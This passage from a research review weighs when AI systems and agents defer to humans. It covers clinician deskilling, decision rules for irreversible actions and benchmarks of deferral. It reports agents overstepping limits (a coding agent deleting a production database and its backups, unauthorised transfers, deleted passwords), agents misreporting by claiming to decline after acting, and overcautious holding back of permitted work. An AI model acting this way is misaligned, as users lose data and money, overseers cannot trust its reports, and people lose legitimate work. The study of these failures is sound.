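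The study has serious limits. It did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes over the same period could have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, largely because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

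Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

In a published response, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians may be shifting their attention to other parts of the task. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

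A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
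| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could hide a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm might therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would not help people who work with a deferral system, because the system stays in use.

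A Japanese study also tested doctors while they were still using AI for other patients, but over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, and found no decline in detection rates in the unaided ones. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. As in Norway, growing experience over that time could hide a loss of skill.

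Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, dispute the reassuring interpretation. Doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, so Henry and East suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They think an unmeasured difference between the two groups of patients is a more likely explanation.

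The evidence on lost skill is therefore mixed, and these studies all concern AI that assists a doctor who still examines every patient. With deferral, the expert never sees the cases the AI handles, so the loss of practice could be greater.

### Measuring the experts again

Developers should measure the experts both before and after launch. Anyone who compared the Polish figures only after launch would have credited the AI with a gain of 2.9 points. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

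The developer can compare the experts' decisions on deferred cases with the eventual diagnoses and with the answers the model would have given. The system can record those answers without showing them to the experts. The developer can make the same comparison for cases the system would normally keep by sending the experts a small random share of them, which also gives the experts some practice on such cases.

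Such checks need a lot of data. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 900 cases. Sensitivity is harder to measure because only exams with cancer count towards it. With 100 cancers, the margin is about 6 points. At the cancer prevalence among exams left after triage in AITIC, radiologists would have to read about 4,700 exams to find 100 cancers.

Inserting old exams with known diagnoses into the queue gives an answer sooner. Experts should not be able to tell which exams these are, and each one uses some of their capacity. Too many known cancers would also distort the result. Adding two known cancers to every 100 exams in the AITIC pile would roughly double the prevalence, and radiologists might then catch a larger share of cancers than they do in normal work. Keeping prevalence at 2.1% would take about 46 known normal exams for each known cancer.

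The developer also chooses what the expert sees. Experiments by Bondi, Agarwal and their colleagues support telling experts that the system deferred and giving them information the model lacked, such as the clinical history, while hiding the model's prediction. A developer could compromise by revealing the prediction only after the expert has recorded a first opinion. The safety net in the German PRAIM study did this, but the study did not test whether showing the alerts from the start would have been worse. Any change to the display can alter the experts' accuracy, so the developer has to measure it again and update the deferral policy.

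## How should the possibility of irreversible harm change the rule for deferring?

Chow's rule and the comparison rule suit systems that label cases. Both rules depend on the assumptions that an error does roughly the same harm each time, that one decision doesn't affect the next, and that the system can learn from its mistakes and carry on. An AI agent's actions can violate all three assumptions.

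Some of an agent's errors do far more harm than others. A file it wrongly deletes may be a cache that the computer will rebuild or the only copy of a thesis. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing when agents ask before acting, includes this contrast and another between moving a file to the Trash and deleting it permanently.

One action can also rule out later ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. If the agent cancels first and then finds no suitable seat, the traveller has no flight at all. The agent could avoid this with almost no extra effort by checking for seats before cancelling.

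Finally, some errors remove the chance to correct them through later attempts, as when an agent destroys a company's only customer records. A classifier that mislabels a post can still do better on the next one.

### The value of asking

Let *p* be the probability that an action causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and *c* the cost of asking. (This *d* is unrelated to the rejection cost in Chow's rule.) If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the reviewer still lets a harmful action through with probability 1 − *d*, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost of asking. The value of asking is the difference:

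$$pL-\big[p(1-d)L+c\big]=p\times L\times d-c.$$

The cost *c* includes the reviewer's time and the harmless work the reviewer wrongly blocks. If a review takes $3 worth of time and blocks 1% of harmless actions, and each wrongly blocked action costs $200, *c* is about $5.

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of causing a loss of $1,000,000 (*L*), and the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions (*d*). Acting alone has an expected loss of $1,000. A review costs $5 (*c*) and reduces that loss by $600, for a net benefit of $595. Review breaks even when *d* falls to *c*/(*pL*), or 0.5%, which means catching one harmful action in 200.

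This calculation holds *c* fixed, so it assumes that the reviewer rarely blocks harmless work. A reviewer who rejected 1% of requests at random would also catch 1% of the harmful ones, which would save $10 per request on average. But if each wrongly blocked action cost $2,000, the rejections would cost about $20 per request, and asking would cost more than it saved.

Requests can also reduce each other's value. If a stream of trivial questions makes the reviewer less attentive and *d* drops from 60% to 40%, each high-stakes request is worth $200 less. An agent that asks whenever the formula gives even a slightly positive result could therefore lose more than it gains.

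Rearranging the formula gives a threshold for *p*. The agent should ask when *p* is above *c*/(*dL*), which depends heavily on the possible loss:

| Possible loss | Ask if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| $100 | 8.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.083% (1 in 1,200) |
| $1,000,000 | 0.00083% (1 in 120,000) |

No single confidence threshold suits all three rows. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, sets different penalties for different kinds of doubt. With its example penalties, if the only doubt is whether a command is clear or ambiguous, the robot should act when its confidence that the command is clear exceeds 83.3%. If the alternative is that the command is unsafe, the threshold rises to 94.7%.

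An agent can sometimes reduce *L* instead of asking. If it moves a folder to the Trash by mistake, the user can restore it in a few minutes, as long as they notice before emptying the Trash.

A rule based only on expected loss can let an agent act despite a substantial chance of serious harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, therefore adds a fixed limit on the probability of a serious loss. The agent may act only if that probability is below the limit and the expected loss is both acceptable and no greater than the loss from abstaining. For example, a 2% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of $40. If abstaining costs $50, an agent that considers only expected loss would act, but one that also caps the chance of losing more than $100 at 1% would not.

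The agent can also pay for more information before choosing. In this example, suppose a $5 check would reveal for certain whether the action is harmful. The agent would then abstain only 2% of the time, at an average cost of $1. Including the check, the average total would be $6, compared with $50 for abstaining straight away.

### Why the chance of harm is hard to learn

A spotless record is weak evidence that *p* is very small. If each of *n* independent actions has probability *p* of causing harm, the probability that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact bound, and 3/*n* is a close approximation because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

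$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the approximation to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it when there were more than 30 patients.

Showing that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless actions, or ten months' work for an agent that takes 100 such actions a day. If one action during that time is harmful, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Reaching the 1 in 120,000 threshold in the table would take 360,000 harmless actions.

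The actions in an agent's track record also have to be comparable to the one it is considering. Safely deleting 30,000 cache files is almost no evidence that an agent can safely delete a customer database, and an update to the model or its tools can make the earlier record irrelevant.

Collecting the evidence without reviews could be ruinous. If *p* is really 0.1%, then 30,000 unreviewed actions would cause about 30 losses of $1,000,000 each. With the reviewer from the example, about 12 of those losses would still occur, and the reviews would cost $150,000.

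To give an expected loss, though, the formula needs the average over all the plausible values of *p*, not the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with a blood test for rare metabolic disorders. The test had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. Using the average false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Using the seemingly cautious upper bound, 3 in 13,000, understated that chance at 1.8%.

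The average depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned to different values of *p* before seeing the data. Two common priors, both meant to be neutral, give different results after 30,000 harmless actions. The uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives an average of about 1 in 30,000, so in the $1,000,000 example asking is still worth $15. The Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 60,000, so asking is worth only $5.

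Winkler and colleagues recommend using real background knowledge instead. Their example is a new contrast medium for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, which put the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. Starting from the older medium's known risk of 0.15%, they estimated the new medium's average risk at 0.022%. A developer can do the same for an AI agent only with good records of similar agents doing similar work.

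### Holding an action

An agent can also hold off on an action while it waits for an answer, looks for more information or does other work. This matters most when reviewers are busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, congestion lowers the threshold for deferring, but an agent that is unsure about an irreversible action can often wait instead.

In the main example, asking is worth $595 before counting any delay beyond what *c* already covers. If each hour of waiting costs $20, the agent can wait nearly 30 hours before the delay uses up that value. At $1,000 an hour, it can wait only about 36 minutes.

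Waiting is safe when the situation is stable and the action will still be possible later, as with clearing out old files. The wait also has to start early enough. In the flight example, the agent should wait before it cancels the booking, because waiting afterwards leaves the traveller stranded.

Waiting for a human can itself cause irreversible harm. For example, if a security agent sees an intruder copying data, more may be lost every minute it waits. The agent then has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. Its operator should decide in advance what it will do if nobody answers, preferably something reversible, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

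*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out how to time questions when several agents rely on the same person for answers. Each agent lacks one piece of information and is penalized for every period in which its task is unfinished. It can search for the information, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes another less worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the third has only a 10% chance.

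An agent with plenty of other work may do better by asking early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the best order depends on all the questions waiting. Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules. The model includes the cost of delay but no harmful actions, and it assumes the person always answers correctly.

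### The value of keeping an option open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model with two periods. A landowner can develop a tract now, or preserve it and decide again later, when its future benefits are known. Development is irreversible, so developing now removes the later choice.

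Let $B_0$ be the future benefit if the land stays preserved and $B_1$ the future benefit if it is developed. The value of being able to learn before choosing is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(B_0,B_1)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[B_0],\,\mathbb{E}[B_1]\big).$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing from averages alone. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

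The same calculation applies to the folder from the first section. Suppose that deleting it frees disk space worth $20, but there is a 10% chance that it holds data worth $150. Deleting it now gains $5 on average, and keeping it forever gains nothing. If the agent waits a day and the user then says what the folder contains, the agent deletes it 90% of the time, for an average gain of $18, so learning before choosing is worth $13.

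The formula for asking gives the same figure if the user always knows the answer and asking is free. Deleting valuable data loses $150 but still frees $20 worth of space, so the loss *L* is $130, and 10% of that is $13.

If a day without the disk space costs $4, the net gain from postponing the decision is $9. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this net gain from quasi-option value, which here is the $13 value of learning if the agent keeps the folder for now.

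This advantage disappears if the agent can't learn anything by waiting. If nobody knows what is in the folder and the agent has no way to find out, another day of waiting costs $4 and gains nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point and adds a case in which delay is harmful. Postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming to continue, so a decision-maker has to weigh both.

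### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

An agent that starts out ignorant can't discover which actions are catastrophic by trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether such an agent can learn safely from an expert mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it at every step, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

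The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps *T* grows, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The result rests on three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question before the agent has to act.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.
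- Advice carries over between similar situations.

The last assumption, called local generalization, has a precise form. Let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and $\mu(x,a)$ the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there. For some constant *K*, every pair of situations must satisfy

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

So if situations *x* and *x*′ are close, using the mentor's advice for *x*′ in *x* is only slightly riskier than using the right advice.

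Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides the situations into many small regions, where the agent learns nothing about one region from advice about another. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess in them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

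When the class of policies is learnable, a simple method works. The agent limits how often it is wrong by using a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and it asks the mentor about some steps at random to keep improving the predictions. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the predicted action.

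This model covers only the risk of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also have to achieve something, in a world where actions permanently change which situations come next. In the paper's example, an agent without help can only guess between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high rewards forever, and the other to "Hell", with low rewards forever.

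Some earlier research measured only how well an agent acted in the situations it had reached. By that standard, an agent stuck in Hell scores perfectly, because no action there changes its reward. The 2025 paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it counts the mistake that led to Hell. It proves that the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

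How quickly they do so depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows how the upper bounds shrink with *T*, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Upper bound on | General form | *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of catastrophe (2024) | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{-1/21}$ |
| Share of steps with a question (2024) | $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/42}$ |
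| Reward lost per step, and share of steps with a question (2025) | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/22}$ |

With ten dimensions, halving the 2025 bounds takes about four million times as many steps. Describing a real computer system would require far more dimensions. The results therefore prove that safe learning is possible in principle, but they don't give a practical limit on the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could reduce that number considerably.

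The assumptions are also hard to meet. The agent has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do. The measure has to reflect consequences as well as appearance, because two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects. The agent must also be able to observe everything relevant about its situation.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be equally careless. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, whereas real experts tire, take time to answer, and judge cases differently once a deferral system is in place.

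*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains or follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Acting can gain at most a fixed amount but can lose any amount. Abstaining gains and loses nothing, but the agent doesn't learn what acting would have done.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops wherever the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. If situations come from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step relative to the best possible choices approaches zero.

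If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to experiment, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should always abstain. That advice depends on abstaining being harmless, so it doesn't help a security agent watching an intruder copy data.

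## How well do today's AI agents know when to ask?

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the same command deleted the backups stored with the database. According to Crane's account, as quoted in an AI Incident Database report, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into an obstacle and, on its own initiative, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

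Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command. Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware, people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to software deletions too. This change lowers *L*, the loss from a harmful action in the previous section's formula, even if the agent never asks.

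One case cannot show how often agents make this kind of mistake. To measure that, researchers either show a model a proposed action and ask whether the action should go ahead, or give an agent a task in a simulated environment and record what it does.

### Judging a proposed action

*DelegationBench*, published in October 2026, uses both methods. Each of its 156 scenarios has a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model that judges the action chooses one of four responses:

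- act now
- ask for permission, if the action is clear but the user should approve it first
- request a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means
- refuse, for example because the action would be harmful

Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two versions in a pair differ in whether the user asked for the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has either asked it to or only asked which of tomorrow's appointments conflict.

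Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. They chose "act" for 69 of these, "ask" for 71, "request" for eight and "refuse" for one. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error rates below therefore measure disagreement with three students who often disagreed among themselves. Under-deferral means acting when the majority would not have, and over-deferral means not acting when the majority would have.

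| Model | Under-deferral | Over-deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

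The models had similar rates of over-deferral but differed widely in how often they acted when the students would have held back.

Agreement with people can be a misleading measure. The researchers showed this with a simple keyword rule that they wrote after seeing the scenarios. The rule requests a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It matched the students' choice in 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision differed between the two versions in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models' rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model, yet it acted equally often in both versions of all 12 pairs about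 how serious a mistake would be.

The models responded most to whether the user had asked for the action. When the user hadn't, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, but that effect is harder to isolate because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. Across five equivalent formats of the question, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by 52.5 points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

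*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) also asked models to judge proposed actions, but found almost no under-deferral. Its 106 scenarios describe workplace decisions, many based on public incidents. Across 30 model configurations, the models held back 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed (over-deferral) and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held back (under-deferral). The over-deferral rate is close to the highest in the table, but the under-deferral rate is far below the lowest.

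The dangerous actions in *SteerBench-Work* are easier to recognise. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people, and the evidence includes a legal review that found the method unlawful. All 30 configurations held back the action. *DelegationBench* mostly contains everyday actions, and often the only question is whether the user would want to be asked.

Serdar and Mertayak also wrote 13 "mirrors", each of which resembles a famous incident but includes evidence that the action is safe. The mirror of the debt case involves a single notice, with signed confirmation that it is lawful and that the recipient's records support it. In 24 of the 30 configurations, the model still held the notice back. Overall, models were right on 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors.

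The labels may explain this gap more than the models do. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters, the gap shrank to about 4 points, though the rate of over-deferral was still far higher than the rate of under-deferral (41.1% versus 0.36%). The two groups of actions were also not matched for difficulty, so those that models should have allowed may have been harder to judge.

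Extra reasoning did not reliably help. It raised the over-deferral rate from 14.3% to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it from 80.4% to 44.6% for GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model.

### When the agent has to act

In its second test, *DelegationBench* turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. The agents saw no proposed action and no mention of permission, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. These two models had the lowest under-deferral in the table, so a model's caution in judging actions did not predict how cautiously it would act.

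The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The four listed responses may remind a model to consider permission, while an agent at work has to think of it without a reminder.

When an agent asked, the researchers always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents went ahead after 117 of the 120 questions that only sought permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing and 65% of those that offered an alternative. "Yes" does not answer questions of those two kinds, so an agent that needs a fact has to ask for it explicitly.

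*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. Each task comes with a list of actions the user has not authorised. For example, a user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. It is able to post, but it can finish the task without doing so. A simulated user answers questions and refuses any unauthorised action the agent proposes.

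Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools). The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations, and reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

The consequences also made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the formula for the value of asking, an agent should be much more willing to ask when the possible loss is larger.

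Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Across all four models, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. This association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. The simulated user's refusals may have prevented some violations, but the agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed in other ways.

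*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overreach in programming. Its benchmark, OverEager, has 500 harmless requests. One asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested on this task deleted the passwords.

The software around the model affected overreach more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Across the same three models, overreach ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

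The true rates are probably somewhat lower. In a check of 50 runs, a human reviewer rejected about a quarter of the violations flagged by the automatic scoring, all in one type of task. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports overreach in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks, but it generates scenarios specifically to provoke overreach.

Models allow only 1% of dangerous actions in SteerBench-Work but overstep in about a fifth of tasks in AuthorizationBench and OverEager, but the tasks differ. In SteerBench-Work, the model receives an action already singled out for review, along with the evidence, and only has to decide whether to allow it. In the other two, the agent has to notice, in the middle of other work, that its next step needs permission. Those two benchmarks also don't count needless questions as errors, so an agent that asked about everything would do well on overreach.

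The same model can be too cautious in some cases and overstep in others. In *SteerBench-Work*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back all 50 actions it should have held back, but also about a third of those it should have allowed. In Claude Code, it overstepped in 27.7% of OverEager tasks. Training an agent to be more cautious in general could reduce overstepping but make it hold back more actions it should allow.

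### Stopping partway through a task

AgentAbstain, published by Liu and colleagues in July 2026, tests whether agents stop when they should, including when the reason to stop appears only after the work has begun. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent can complete one task in each pair as requested. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records. To pass this second task, the agent has to withhold the critical action, if there is one, and either decline explicitly or ask for clarification.

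An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and guessing scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

| Developer or type | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 39.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, Sonnet 4.6 53.4%, Haiku 4.5 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 52.5%, GPT-5 49.6%, GPT-5.4 48.7%, GPT-5.2 42.9%, GPT-5.1 40.6%, GPT-4o 33.0% |
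| Open-weight | GLM-5 47.8%, GPT-OSS-120B 46.2%, MiniMax M2.5 41.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 41.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.9%, Kimi K2.5 33.4% |

The two best models had different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead with 90.5% of the tasks it should have done, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. But it stopped on 65.4% of the tasks it should not have done, compared with 79.0% for Claude.

The 17 models averaged 80.6% and 59.1% on the two abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, the average model would pass about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), and the actual average was 45.7%. An agent's ability to do a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will stop when it should.

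As in AuthorizationBench, a task's consequences had little effect on whether the models declined it. When the models should have stopped, they declined 63.0% of tasks that would change something and 62.0% of tasks that only asked for information.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then claimed to have declined. This is especially dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. On tasks that would change something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models also made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

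Checking before acting would have prevented some of these failures. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. But in 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output and carried on anyway.

### What instructions can change

Models do much better when someone states the limits. *DelegationBench* gave three models written policies on when to act and when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also made the right decision at all 17 points taken from simulated retail tasks. Their errors in the main test therefore came from having to work out what the user would want, not from a general inability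 to follow rules.

Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks, each with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Without the passage, the rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. They had picked these tasks by hand, and when they varied other features of the tasks at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Even so, a benchmark that spells out the limits in its prompts could understate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

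Users cannot list every forbidden action in advance, but telling an agent to stop when in doubt requires less foresight. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested such an instruction on 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools and creates situations meant to make the agent fail. In these scenarios, the user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important.

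Each model worked with three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The third prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the first prompt with the third for five of the models.

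| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with the third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Helpfulness fell by an average of 0.10 for the six proprietary models but rose by an average of 0.04 for the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, so the overall average loss was small. Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness partly because it had scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The scores also all come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which was itself among the models tested.

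The scenarios were designed to go wrong, so quitting was the right choice more often than it would be in everyday work. Unlike AgentAbstain, the study had no matching set of safe tasks, so it could not measure how much harmless work the instruction would stop. An agent that literally followed an instruction to quit whenever it could not rule out negative consequences would almost never act.

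## How can agents be trained to defer, and who answers them?

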